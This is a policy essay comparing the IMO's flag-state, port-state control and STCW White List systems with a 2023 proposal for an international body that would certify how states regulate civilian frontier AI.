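# The IMO's flag-state and port-state system as a model for international AI governance

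## How port states came to check the work of flag states, 1958 to 1995

In international shipping, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, adopts the rules. The state that registers a ship applies them, and the states whose ports the ship enters check that work. Robert Trager and co-authors used this arrangement as one model for an international body that would certify how states regulate civilian AI in their 2023 paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

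### Flags and the duties that come with them

Every merchant ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called its flag state. That state's law governs the ship wherever it sails. The owner, builder and crew may all come from other countries, and the ship may never visit its flag state.

The basic rules are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in 1982 and which took effect in 1994. Under Article 91, each state may set its own conditions for registration, but a "genuine link" must exist between the state and the ship. Under Article 92, a ship sails under one flag only and, with few exceptions, is under that state's jurisdiction alone on the high seas. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in "administrative, technical and social matters", have qualified surveyors examine them, ensure that masters and officers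 are competent, and follow generally accepted international standards. Another state that has clear grounds to think a flag state is failing in these duties may report the facts to it, and the flag state must then investigate, but the article gives the reporting state no further remedy.

The 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas introduced the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea kept the requirement, but neither convention defines the link. A 1986 UN treaty set out rules on ownership, management and crewing to define it, but too few states ratified the treaty for it to take effect. In 1999, in the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot challenge a ship's registration because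 the link is missing.

The IMO cannot enforce its treaties itself. Its founding convention, in force since 1958, gives it the power to draft and adopt treaties on safety, pollution and training. Each treaty binds only the states that accept it, and those states must write it into their own law and apply it to their own ships. The IMO has no inspectors with the right to board ships, and it cannot fine owners or cancel registrations. Governments never gave it these powers, which would have reduced flag states' authority over their own ships.

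### Open registries

An open registry is a ship register that accepts foreign owners. Critics call it a flag of convenience when owners choose it for light regulation or low cost. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s. Liberia opened its register in 1948 and had the largest merchant fleet in the world by the late 1960s. Owners paid less tax and could hire crews of any nationality at lower wages, and some also escaped close supervision.

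Registering ships became a business for flag states, which earn fees and tonnage taxes on each ship. An owner who finds one state too strict can easily register with another. A strict flag state therefore loses income, while others get most of the benefit, because if a badly kept ship has an accident, it is likely to be on another country's coast. Many flag states also delegate their surveys to classification societies, private bodies that set technical standards for ships (port inspectors call them "recognised organisations" when they act for a state). The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society.

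The flag state's own interest is therefore a weak guarantee of good supervision, though an open registry need not be lax. In the 1970s there was little else to ensure that ships were properly supervised.

### The Amoco Cadiz and the Paris Memorandum

On 16 March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam, lost its steering in a storm and ran aground off Brittany. *Amoco Cadiz*, an account by Cedre, the French spill-response centre created in response to the disaster, puts the cargo at 223,000 tonnes of crude oil and the polluted shoreline at 360 kilometres. France and the affected communities sued the Amoco company in the United States and after 14 years obtained less than half of what they had claimed. A flag state is supposed to supervise how a ship's condition is monitored, how its crew is trained and how safety is managed on board. The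 German flag authority, in Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, blames the disaster on weaknesses in all three, as well as on the steering breakdown.

Port states already had the legal means to act, because a port is part of a state's territory and a ship that enters it voluntarily comes under that state's jurisdiction. Several west European maritime authorities had signed a memorandum in The Hague two weeks before the Amoco Cadiz spill of March 1978, but it dealt mainly with seafarers' living and working conditions. Public outcry after the spill pushed governments towards a broader agreement, according to the Paris MoU's own account of its history. Fourteen countries signed that agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, in January 1982, and it took effect on 1 July. It covered safety and pollution as well as labour conditions.

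Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships in port, with power to detain those that breach international standards. Countries could do this separately, but a strict one would risk driving traffic to laxer ports nearby, and a ship might face the same inspection at every stop. The memorandum dealt with both problems by having the authorities inspect on common terms and share their results. Its preamble still places "the principal responsibility" on the flag state. Port states were to be a second line of defence. They adopted no new safety standards, and their inspectors check ships against existing IMO and International Labour Organization treaties.

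Other regions copied the model. Latin American authorities concluded the Viña del Mar agreement in 1992, and Asian and Pacific authorities concluded the Tokyo memorandum in 1993. Agreements for the Caribbean, the Mediterranean, the Indian Ocean, west and central Africa, the Black Sea and the Gulf followed between 1996 and 2004. The United States runs its own programme through the Coast Guard. In 1995 the European Union turned the voluntary arrangement between administrations into a legal duty for its member states. The Paris agreement now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022.

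### An inspection from start to finish

In 1982 each authority agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called in a year. Authorities now select ships by risk, using a shared database that recalculates every ship's risk profile daily. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), an unofficial consolidated text, sets out a points scheme in which five points make a ship high-risk. Tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and passenger ships start with two points. Being over twelve years old adds one, and flying a flag on the agreement's black list adds one or two. A poor record for the operating company, the classification society or the ship itself adds more.

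A fifteen-year-old bulk carrier with no other marks against it scores three points under a white-list flag and counts as a standard risk. Under the flag of Comoros, which is currently in the worst band of the black list, the same ship scores five and counts as a high risk. According to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), the British notice on these rules, inspections become mandatory six months after the last one for a high-risk ship, twelve months for a standard-risk ship and thirty-six for a low-risk ship. Inspectors also board any ship that has a collision on its way into port or is accused of illegal discharge, however recent its last inspection.

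The inspector first checks the certificates, which the flag state or a classification society has issued as evidence that the ship complies with each treaty, and then walks through the bridge, decks, engine room and living quarters. If the papers are valid and the ship looks sound, the inspection normally ends there. A more detailed inspection requires "clear grounds" for believing that the ship, its equipment or its crew falls substantially short of the treaties' requirements. Clear grounds include an invalid certificate, missing equipment, serious corrosion, or key crew members who cannot talk to each other or do not know essential procedures. High-risk ships, and tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships over twelve years old, get an expanded inspection even without clear grounds.

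Most faults lead only to an order to repair. If a deficiency is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port state detains the ship and notifies the flag state in writing. The ship may leave once the hazard is gone and the owner has paid the inspection costs or guaranteed payment. If the port lacks the means for a repair, the authority can let the ship sail to a named yard under conditions. Owners may appeal, but the ship stays detained during the appeal, and an owner who alleges undue delay has to prove it.

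Repeated detention leads to a ban from every port in the region. Under the consolidated text, a ship with a black-list flag is banned after more than two detentions in 36 months, and a ship with a grey-list flag after more than two in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least twelve. A third lasts at least 24 months and becomes permanent unless the ship has by then acquired, among other things, a white-list flag and a high-performing operator. A ban still applies if the ship changes flag or owner, so owners cannot avoid it by re-registering the ship, which is easy to do.

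A flag state might also try to avoid these checks by not ratifying the treaties. To prevent this, several IMO conventions contain the principle of "no more favourable treatment", which the memorandum applies to all the treaties it covers. Ships of a non-party state lack treaty certificates that an inspector can accept as evidence of compliance, so they automatically get a more detailed inspection, and their condition must be compatible with the aims of the treaty. The non-party state takes on no obligation, but its ships must meet the standard to use the port. Each port authority enforces only the treaties that its own state has accepted.

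### How the Paris agreement ranks flags

Each year the Paris authorities sort flags into white, grey and black lists by their detentions over the previous three calendar years. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives the formula. With N inspections, an allowable detention rate p of 7%, and z = 1.645 for 95% certainty, the two limits are:

- black-to-grey limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))
- grey-to-white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

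For 100 inspections, Np is 7 and the square root is about 2.55, so the limits are 11.7 and 2.3. A flag with twelve or more detentions goes on the black list, and one with two or fewer goes on the white list. A flag with three to eleven is grey, meaning that its detention rate is not far enough from 7% to rule out chance.

The figures below, with rates worked out from the counts in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), show some results of this method.

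| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three big open registries are all on the white list, so open registration does not necessarily mean poor performance. But the 7% yardstick is lenient. The average detention rate over these three years was about 4%, and Panama and Liberia were both above it. India has a lower rate than any of the three but is on the grey list, because 45 inspections are too few to rule out luck as the reason it had only one detention.

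The present lists run until 6 July 2027, and both their names and the method behind them are about to change. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) already refers to high, medium and low performance lists, under a method that the Paris authorities adopted in 2019. It also extends bans for repeated detention to ships of every flag. For classification societies, the Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* defines high performance as a detention rate below the average and low performance as a rate at least twice the average. It describes this change as consistent with the treatment of flags. If the same cut-offs apply to flags, Panama and Liberia would drop to the medium performance list on their present records.

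The Paris white list is based on how often inspectors detained a flag's ships. It is unrelated to the IMO's STCW White List, which lists states that have shown they fully implement the treaty on seafarers' training and certification.

A flag's standing can also vary by region. Sierra Leone is on the Paris MOU's grey list, but in the Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List* for the same three years it is in the lowest category, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. Different ships call in different regions, and inspectors may also be stricter in some regions than in others.

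### Do inspections make ships safer?

Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008), in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections*, compared the results of successive inspections in Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. They estimated that an inspection reduced the deficiencies reported at the next one by 63%. This probably overstates the effect, because a ship with an unusually bad result will tend to do better next time even if nobody intervenes, and ships that stop calling drop out of the data. Fewer deficiencies also may not mean fewer accidents, since owners who fix what is on the inspector's list will improve their score even if they neglect everything else.

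Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses studied accidents directly in *Econometric Analysis on the Effect of Port State Control Inspections on the Probability of Casualty* (2007). They joined inspection records from several regional regimes to casualty records and used logistic regression to estimate how inspection changed a ship's chance of a casualty. Inspections appeared to reduce the most serious casualties somewhat, and they also found room for better targeting. The likely bias here is in the opposite direction, toward understating the benefit, because authorities choose ships that look dangerous. Unless the model accounts for everything that worried the inspector, it will attribute some of those ships' existing risk to inspection.

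A later paper by Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij (2011), *Estimated Incident Cost Savings in Shipping Due to Inspections*, covered more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, with port state inspections from the United States and Australia. It estimated that an inspection saved roughly $70,000 to $190,000 on average by lowering the risk of total loss, but that the median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a minority of risky ships, which is a good argument for using risk to choose which ships to inspect. The dollar values depend on assumptions about the cost of losing a ship.

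None of these studies assigned inspections at random, and a port authority seems unlikely to agree to that. Still, their findings agree, and I would trust them more than the regimes' own claims. For example, *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* treats a correlation between casualty and detention rates as proof of success, but better ships would lower both rates even without inspections.

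The detention rate under the Paris MoU has risen in recent years. In 2025 its member authorities carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 9,879 of them, detained ships in 688 cases and issued 19 bans. The detention rate was 4.18%, up from 4.03% in 2024, 3.86% in 2023 and 2.99% in 2019, though it had been 3.87% in 2016. A rising rate may mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or better targeting, and the Paris MoU found no particular type of deficiency behind the increase. Port inspectors don't board ships that pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port, so the figures leave out some substandard ships, including parts of the shadow fleet, which hides its ownership or movements to evade sanctions or safety rules.

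## How the IMO reviews states: the White List and the audits, 1995 to 2026

A port inspector can read an officer's certificate and watch the crew run a fire drill, but cannot see the college that taught the officer or the exam the officer passed. Both may be in a third country, as when a ship registered in Liberia sails into Rotterdam with officers certified in Manila. Ship inspections are therefore a weak check on training, and training was the first area where governments let the IMO examine how states carry out a treaty.

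### Why the 1995 revision gave the IMO a monitoring role

The STCW Convention, adopted in 1978 and in force from 1984, set the first worldwide minimum standards for the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. Until then each government had set its own. The new standards were loose, and critics complained that each state could interpret their vague phrases in its own way, according to Ship Technology's history of the treaty. A state could join the convention, issue certificates and examine its officers to almost any standard, and the IMO had no authority to ask how it did so. Shipowners also objected, and their main international association, the International Chamber of Shipping, led the industry's call for a full revision in the early 1990s.

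Governments adopted the revision in 1995, and it took effect in February 1997. It added a detailed code of the skills that each rank must demonstrate. The revision also required every party to send the IMO detailed information on the measures it had taken to comply, according to the IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code*. The IMO reviews that information and publishes a list of confirmed parties, unofficially known as the White List.

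In January 2001, William O'Neil, then the IMO's Secretary-General, told the organisation's training sub-committee that the first list was a milestone. According to the IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2001), his reason was that no earlier IMO treaty had given the organisation any part in monitoring implementation. Its new role was limited to reading what states sent it and deciding whether the documents showed compliance, and it gained no power over any certificate, college or ship.

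### From a state's report to the list

Under regulation I/7 of the revised convention, a state reports to the Secretary-General on its laws, its training courses and examinations, and how it issues certificates. The Secretary-General passes the report to a panel of "competent persons". According to an IMO circular on their appointment, governments recommend these experts and the Maritime Safety Committee, the IMO's main safety body, approves them. The panel works from documents and can ask the state for clarification. The Secretary-General then reports to the Committee, which confirms the parties whose information demonstrates that they give the convention "full and complete effect". This confirmation covers only the information submitted, since nobody from the IMO has observed the training.

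Regulation I/8 also requires each state to run a quality system for training and certification and have it independently evaluated at least every five years. The evaluators must not be involved in the work they examine, but the state arranges the evaluation. It sends the results to the IMO, where competent persons review them as they did the first report. Regulation I/7 requires the Committee to review the list and keep on it only the parties that still show full compliance.

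In the first round, existing parties had to report by 1 August 1998. O'Neil had planned to present the results in the first half of 2000, but too few panels had finished. By the Committee's next session, the panels had completed all but five of the original 82 evaluations, and 17 more states had sent their papers after the deadline. In December 2000 the Committee endorsed a list of 71 countries and one associate member, according to MarineLink's *71 Countries Make IMO's Initial STCW White List*. Most of the assessed states therefore passed at the first attempt. By February 2019 the list had grown to 129 states (press reports gave the number as 130).

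### What a place on the list is worth

A place on the White List lets other parties accept a state's certificates in principle. It can also affect how port inspectors treat the state's ships. When the first list came out, MarineLink expected inspectors to increasingly target ships flying the flags of unlisted states. A listed flag state may also adopt a policy of refusing seafarers whose certificates come from unlisted countries.

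Absence from the White List has less legal effect than its reputation suggests. It does not invalidate a country's certificates, and the convention does not stop shipowners from hiring people who hold them. The Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, says unlisted states are on a "black list", and that their ships risk being refused or detained and their officers risk being rejected. Other states may react in these ways, but the convention does not require them to.

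Listing also does not oblige anyone to accept a certificate. Under regulation I/10, a flag state that wants to employ officers with foreign certificates must first satisfy itself that their training met the convention's standard, which can include inspecting the facilities. It then issues its own endorsement recognising each certificate. When a member of the House of Lords asked the British government in March 2001 whether the White List was satisfactory, Lord Macdonald of Tradeston answered that it was a useful guide but "only a starting point for recognition", and that no country should endorse another's certificates purely because of it (Hansard, 2001). On that basis he had no reason to think it unsatisfactory. This is probably the best defence of the list, but it is a modest one, because it holds only if countries do not rely heavily on the list.

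O'Neil had also warned against treating the list as the sole test of whether seafarers were competent. But he worried that if every flag state inspected every country that supplied its crews, colleges would face a stream of visitors applying different standards, and well-trained seafarers might suffer.

### The European Union and Philippine training

The European Union deals with that problem by inspecting once for all its members. The European Maritime Safety Agency visits countries whose seafarers work on EU-flagged ships, and the European Commission decides whether member states may keep recognising the certificates those countries issue. The longest-running dispute under this arrangement concerns the Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of crews.

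The Manila Times' *Trajectory of Philippine STCW legislation and policy* (2026) traces the case from the agency's first inspection in 2006, which found deficiencies in how the country applied the convention. At the time, a training centre under the labour department was in charge of implementation, a professional licensing commission examined officers, and a technical education authority oversaw the training and certification of ratings, the crew below officer rank. The deficiencies persisted for years, and the Philippine Congress eventually blamed this division of responsibility. In 2014 it passed a law making the Maritime Industry Authority solely responsible for everything under the convention.

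European inspectors kept finding failings, and the Commission warned that it might withdraw recognition, which would have barred newly certified Filipino officers from EU-flagged ships. The Philippines made further efforts to fix the problems, and in March 2023 the Commission decided to keep recognising the certificates. A 2024 law gave the Maritime Industry Authority oversight of higher maritime education as well.

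The Philippines was on the White List in 2019, while the dispute was unresolved. A state could evidently satisfy a panel that read documents even when visiting inspectors found serious faults. The Europeans also returned to check for changes, and they could withhold something the Philippines badly wanted. Even so, the 2023 decision took 17 years to reach. The new laws are good evidence that the pressure made the government act, but weaker evidence that graduates became more competent. Few other flag states could apply such pressure, and a small registry without its own inspectors must rely almost entirely on the list.

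### A list that no state seems to leave

Stewart Inglis, a senior adviser at the International Chamber of Shipping, told Ship Technology that putting countries on the White List had become almost a formality, and that "once on the list, it seems a country may never come off it." The chamber's chairman, Esben Poulsson, had complained that employers now routinely gave certified officers extra training and assessment before sending them to sea. Inglis did not claim that safety was at risk, and he was unsure whether the fault lay with the colleges, the standards or the international oversight.

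The IMO's own staff had already supplied evidence for the complaint about the list. On 22 February 2019 the secretariat submitted a short note, *Communication of information in accordance with the 1978 STCW Convention, as amended* (2019), to the sub-committee on training. The note pointed out that the Maritime Safety Committee had never carried out the review of the list that regulation I/7 requires. The secretariat had therefore done the exercise itself, keeping only the states that had submitted their follow-up reports on time, which left 54 of the 129 listed states.

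Panama, the Bahamas, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden, France, Canada and the Philippines were among the 75 states that dropped off the list. Panama and the Bahamas alone had nearly 10,000 ships between them, according to the Nautilus Federation. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar stayed on. The exercise tested whether a state had sent in its reports by the deadline, not how well it trained its officers, and it is hard to believe that Norway trains its officers worse than North Korea does. The secretariat also excluded states whose late reports the competent persons were still assessing. Governments had been complaining about how long those assessments took, so the review process itself caused some of the backlog.

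The full White List was no better a guide to quality, and would mislead a port inspector or employer who took it as a general sign of a careful administration. It included Comoros, whose ships are now in the worst band of the Paris agreement's black list.

The secretariat proposed publishing the short list alongside the full one and letting states rejoin the short list once they had caught up. This was milder than the removal of 75 states that press reports described, but the sub-committee still did not accept it. South Africa's maritime authority had said that delisting could have major implications for its shipping sector. IIMS, a professional body for marine surveyors, reports in *Over 50% of flag states could be removed from STCW White List* that the sub-committee noted that reporting was the parties' own responsibility, encouraged them to do it properly and asked to return to the subject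 at its next session. This is not surprising, since the IMO's committees are made up of governments, and well over half of the listed ones stood to be embarrassed.

At that next session, in February 2021, the sub-committee spoke of the need to "ensure confidence" in the list and endorsed an action plan, according to the IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping (HTW 7)* (2021). Four years later it accepted that the oversight system was "not sustainable in the long-term", according to the IMO's *Sub-Committee on Human Element, Training and Watchkeeping, 11th session (HTW 11)* (2025). The same meeting heard that more than 150 cases of fraudulent certificates had been detected in 2023 and 2024. A list of states cannot prevent such fraud, because a forger can copy a listed country's certificate just as easily.

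### Auditing the whole administration

The IMO also reviews states through the IMO Member State Audit Scheme (IMSAS). Audits were voluntary when the scheme began in 2006 and became compulsory on 1 January 2016, after governments wrote the scheme into the main treaties on safety, pollution, training, load lines, tonnage and collisions. Regulation I/16 of the STCW Convention, for example, makes every party subject to periodic audits by the IMO.

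The audits are much broader than the White List. They measure how well a state performs its duties as a flag state, port state and coastal state against a single standard, the IMO Instruments Implementation Code. Governments nominate officials as auditors, so states in effect audit one another under the Secretary-General's management. A team visits the country, interviews the administration, checks its records and reports where the state falls short. The state must then identify the root cause of each problem, draw up a corrective action plan and later report its progress.

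Auditors can interpret the rules very literally. The convention requires states to report each year on dispensations, which are temporary permits for seafarers to serve in posts for which they lack the certificate. According to the European Commission's *Union submission to the International Maritime Organization's 1st Intersessional Working Group* (2024), auditors were looking for evidence that states with no dispensations had reported having none. Auditors can easily prove that such a report is missing, but its absence has little bearing on whether the ships are safe. The EU's members asked the IMO to make clear that states with no dispensations did not need to file a report.

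Few people see the audit results for a named country. The IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* explains that one authorised person in each member state has full access to other states' audit reports, corrective action plans and progress comments, while the public sees only what the audited state agrees to release. The secretariat also publishes summaries that combine the findings, root causes and remedies from a group of audits without naming the states. The first four covered 68 audits from 2016 to 2019, and two more had brought the total to 82 by October 2023. The IMO uses these summaries in its rule-making and technical assistance, but a shipowner choosing a flag or a union advising its members cannot use them to tell a good administration from a bad one.

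Confidentiality probably makes states more willing to open their records and admit faults, and coverage has been high. IMO (2026) announced that the first cycle ended in July 2026 with 168 member states audited, or 94% of the membership. Outsiders cannot tell from that figure or the anonymous summaries how many states did well, how many carried out their action plans, or whether ships became safer as a result. The cycle also took more than ten years, so a state audited in 2016 may have changed a great deal since. The second cycle, due to start in July 2027, is meant to address this by monitoring states continuously and first auditing those where the risk seems highest.

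### The plan to join the two systems

The IMO is now revising the whole STCW Convention, and part of that work would merge the convention's oversight system with the audits. The IMO's *Report to the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) sets out principles that the sub-committee approved in February 2026 as a basis for further discussion. Experts would assess a state's independent evaluation as preparation for its next audit. The reporting cycle would match the audit cycle, which could lengthen it from five years to nine. The sub-committee also wants to explore a way to move from the present White List to a new one, and grades or status levels that would let a state's standing change over time. Norway, one of the states that the 2019 exercise would have dropped, is coordinating the work.

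Merging the systems would fix an obvious weakness of the White List, because auditors who visit a country can compare its paperwork with what it does. But a nine-year cycle would leave a failing training system unexamined for almost twice as long as now. A grade based on audit findings would also disclose some of what states have so far been allowed to keep private, because the White List is public and named audit reports are not. The sub-committee has listed transparency and disclosure among the matters still to settle. The Maritime Safety Committee expects to consider the revised convention in 2029 or 2030, and the two systems will run side by side until a new one takes effect.

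| | White List | IMSAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the IMO reviews | A state's training and certification of seafarers | How a state carries out the main IMO treaties as a flag, port and coastal state |
| How | Competent persons read the state's reports and later evaluations | Government-nominated auditors visit and check the administration |
| Who sees the result | Everyone | One authorised person per member state sees named reports; the public gets anonymous summaries unless the state agrees to more |
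| What follows from failure | Removal under the rules, though the Committee had never carried out the required review by 2019 | A corrective action plan and progress reports, with no penalty from the IMO |

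## The 2023 proposal to certify states' regulation of AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described four international bodies that might be useful. One would set safety standards for advanced AI and perhaps check whether states followed them. At its lightest, this checking would rely on states' own reports, as the Paris climate agreement does. At its most intrusive, inspectors would visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues placed the IMO between these extremes, along with the international bodies for aviation and for combating money laundering, because all three monitor how states regulate an industry. They expected agreement to be harder to reach as monitoring became more intrusive.

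They also suggested that states might refuse AI imports from countries that the new body had not certified. A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) built a full proposal around that idea. Three people, including Robert Trager, worked on both papers.

### A body that certifies states

The proposal excludes AI that states build for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues wanted to start with civilian AI partly because private companies were building most of the leading models. US firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Civilian rules also seemed achievable soon, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. They focused on civilian frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because they expected states to agree more easily about threats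 to public safety than about matters such as privacy.

Under national laws alone, a state could help its AI firms by regulating them lightly while people in other countries bore much of the risk. Ship registration has the same problem. Trager and colleagues therefore propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards together with national regulators and certify the states that meet them. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would approve a state's system of regulation and leave the state to regulate firms and products. It would check whether the state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

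Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which each state would require licences for models, for the firms that train them and for data centres. A model would need a licence if its training took more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at twenty times that amount. Before training began, the firm would tell its regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the firm or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.

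The firm's own licence would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for the chips they bought, report customers training frontier models, and refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects. A firm that wanted to evade its regulator would therefore also need a data-centre operator willing to risk its licence.

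Many states could not run such a system. The IAIO could monitor firms for them on request, while the state kept the power to punish. The IAIO would then be certifying a system that it partly ran. Flag states similarly delegate surveys to classification societies, but those societies do not decide whether the flag state's administration passes an IMO audit. Trager and colleagues mention that certifying states that use the IAIO's monitoring might be cheaper, but they do not discuss the conflict of interest.

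The 2023 proposal leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, because the most powerful states disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear weapons. The IAIO could instead be a private non-profit body or a partnership between governments and other groups, and a few states could start it without a treaty. Its board might reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a say.

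### Enforcement through trade

The IAIO would have no more power to punish than the IMO has. Its certificates would matter because of conditional market access, meaning that participating states would allow the import or sale of AI products only if the supply chains ran entirely through certified states. If most large markets adopted this rule, a state with an AI industry would find it expensive to stay uncertified. Participating states could also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states. The proposal makes these export controls optional, and a certified state might still be denied chips, since governments already restrict such exports for other reasons.

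A state that lost sales might complain to the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues argue that the exceptions for safety and security in existing trade agreements would cover the restrictions. A panel might still ask whether the restrictions were necessary, which would depend on how much they contributed to safety and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. An agreed international standard would make them easier to defend. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively, but nobody can show that they do until the standards exist.

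Free-riding is a more basic difficulty. A state that blocks a cheap and useful product from an uncertified country loses that product, while every other country shares the benefit of the block. Each state therefore has good reason to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification. After some lead time, each state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law or lose its certificate. It could then keep buying from uncertified countries only by giving up its own access to certified markets. States that wanted to stop enforcing would have to act together to change the rule, and the difficulty of doing so would protect enforcement.

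Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, calls this the "strong" form of enforcement. In the "basic" form, each state chooses whether to restrict trade. The full proposal presents the strong form as an option. But *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, who helped write the proposal, makes the import ban one of the standards and suggests a ban on chip exports as another.

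The strong form would be harder to launch because it requires more of its founders. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow, until the agreement either reverted to the basic form or collapsed. Each member gives up some trade in return for access to the other members' markets, so the loss of a large market makes membership less worthwhile for everyone who remains.

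The rule also works only if the IAIO withdraws certificates from members that fail to enforce its standards. The IMO's long failure to review its White List is a discouraging precedent.

### The maritime and AI systems side by side

Trager and colleagues do not match the two systems part by part. The table below does so, using their description of the IAIO.

| Shipping | AI proposal | Main difference |
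|---|---|---|
| The flag state supervises its ships and crews | The state where a firm or data centre operates licenses it and its models | A ship has one flag, but an AI product may involve several states |
| The port state inspects foreign ships | The importing state checks where a product's AI comes from | Inspectors judge the ship, while the importer relies on the certification of states |
| The IMO audits states and keeps the White List | The IAIO certifies states | A ship may enter port whatever the IMO thinks of its flag state |
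| Detention of a dangerous ship | A ban on importing or selling the product | The owner can end a detention by repairing the ship, but a developer cannot certify its own state |
| The IMO runs training and advisory missions for governments | The IAIO helps states build regulators and monitors firms on request | The IMO does not inspect ships on a state's behalf |

Suppose a company in uncertified state A trains a model, and a company in certified state B builds it into software for hospitals and offers the software for sale in certified state C. C refuses the software because the model comes from A, even though B is certified and even if the developer was careful. C does not test the model. The company in B could switch to a model from a certified state, or the developer could move its training to one. Otherwise both must wait for A to improve its regulation, and the lost sales give A's government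 a reason to do so.

Under the strong form of enforcement, B should have kept A's model out. The software's arrival in C would suggest that B was not enforcing the rules, and B could lose its certificate. Under the basic form, B may have done nothing wrong, and C's import rule would be the only check.

When a ship flagged in A calls at a port in C, inspectors may select it because A's ships have a bad record, but they detain it only if they find a dangerous fault in the ship itself. A careful shipowner can therefore trade under a flag with a bad record, whereas a careful developer in an uncertified state could not sell to the certified markets. The AI rule is much blunter, but C would not need the ability to judge frontier models. It would still need to know where each product's AI came from, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

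### How the proposal uses the maritime evidence

The proposal discusses the IMO mainly in a single boxed paragraph, which describes the audit scheme and the consequences for a state that stops complying with key standards. Trager and colleagues call these consequences "serious and far reaching". Foreign ports may detain the state's ships or turn them away, and other countries' ships may face inspections and delays after visiting its ports. They conclude that the IMO is a central clearinghouse for information about compliance, which states then use in their own enforcement.

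The quoted words come from the IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, which concerns the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code, not the audits. Governments adopted the code, a set of anti-terrorism rules, in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The text dates from about July 2004, when the code took effect, before even the voluntary audits began. The IMO was predicting that ports would exclude ships without a valid security certificate. In the same set of answers, it denies publishing a black list "of any kind" and explains that the convention gives it no authority to penalise governments or monitor their compliance. It does keep a database of what governments report about their ports, but this falls far short of a clearinghouse for compliance, and the IMO warns readers not to treat a missing entry as proof of failure.

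The mistake does not make the general point false. Port states do detain substandard ships, and detention is expensive. But they act on their own inspectors' findings, not on IMO audits. The maritime record is therefore good evidence that states receiving foreign ships can enforce a common standard, but much weaker evidence that states will shut out another country's products because an international body has judged that country's regulator inadequate.

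One feature of the security code resembles the AI plan more closely than the audits do. According to the IMO, a ship with a valid certificate could still face delays or refusal if it had previously called at a port that failed to comply. The ship would be penalized for where it had been, as the hospital software is because its model came from A.

Trager and colleagues write that mandatory enforcement "has worked well" in some aspects of maritime regulation under the IMO. They cite no source and name no treaty. The closest example from the history of port inspections is probably the European Union's 1995 law requiring its members to inspect foreign ships, but the EU imposed that duty, not the IMO.

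The terms "White List" and "STCW" appear nowhere in the paper, including its notes and bibliography. The omission is surprising because the White List is the closest thing in shipping to what the IAIO would do. It would have been a useful precedent for the proposal, though an awkward one, since states seem never to leave the list.

### Aviation and money laundering

The figures that Trager and colleagues give as evidence of success come from their other two models, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). ICAO is a UN agency that sets aviation standards and audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic services. FATF is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists states whose controls are weak.

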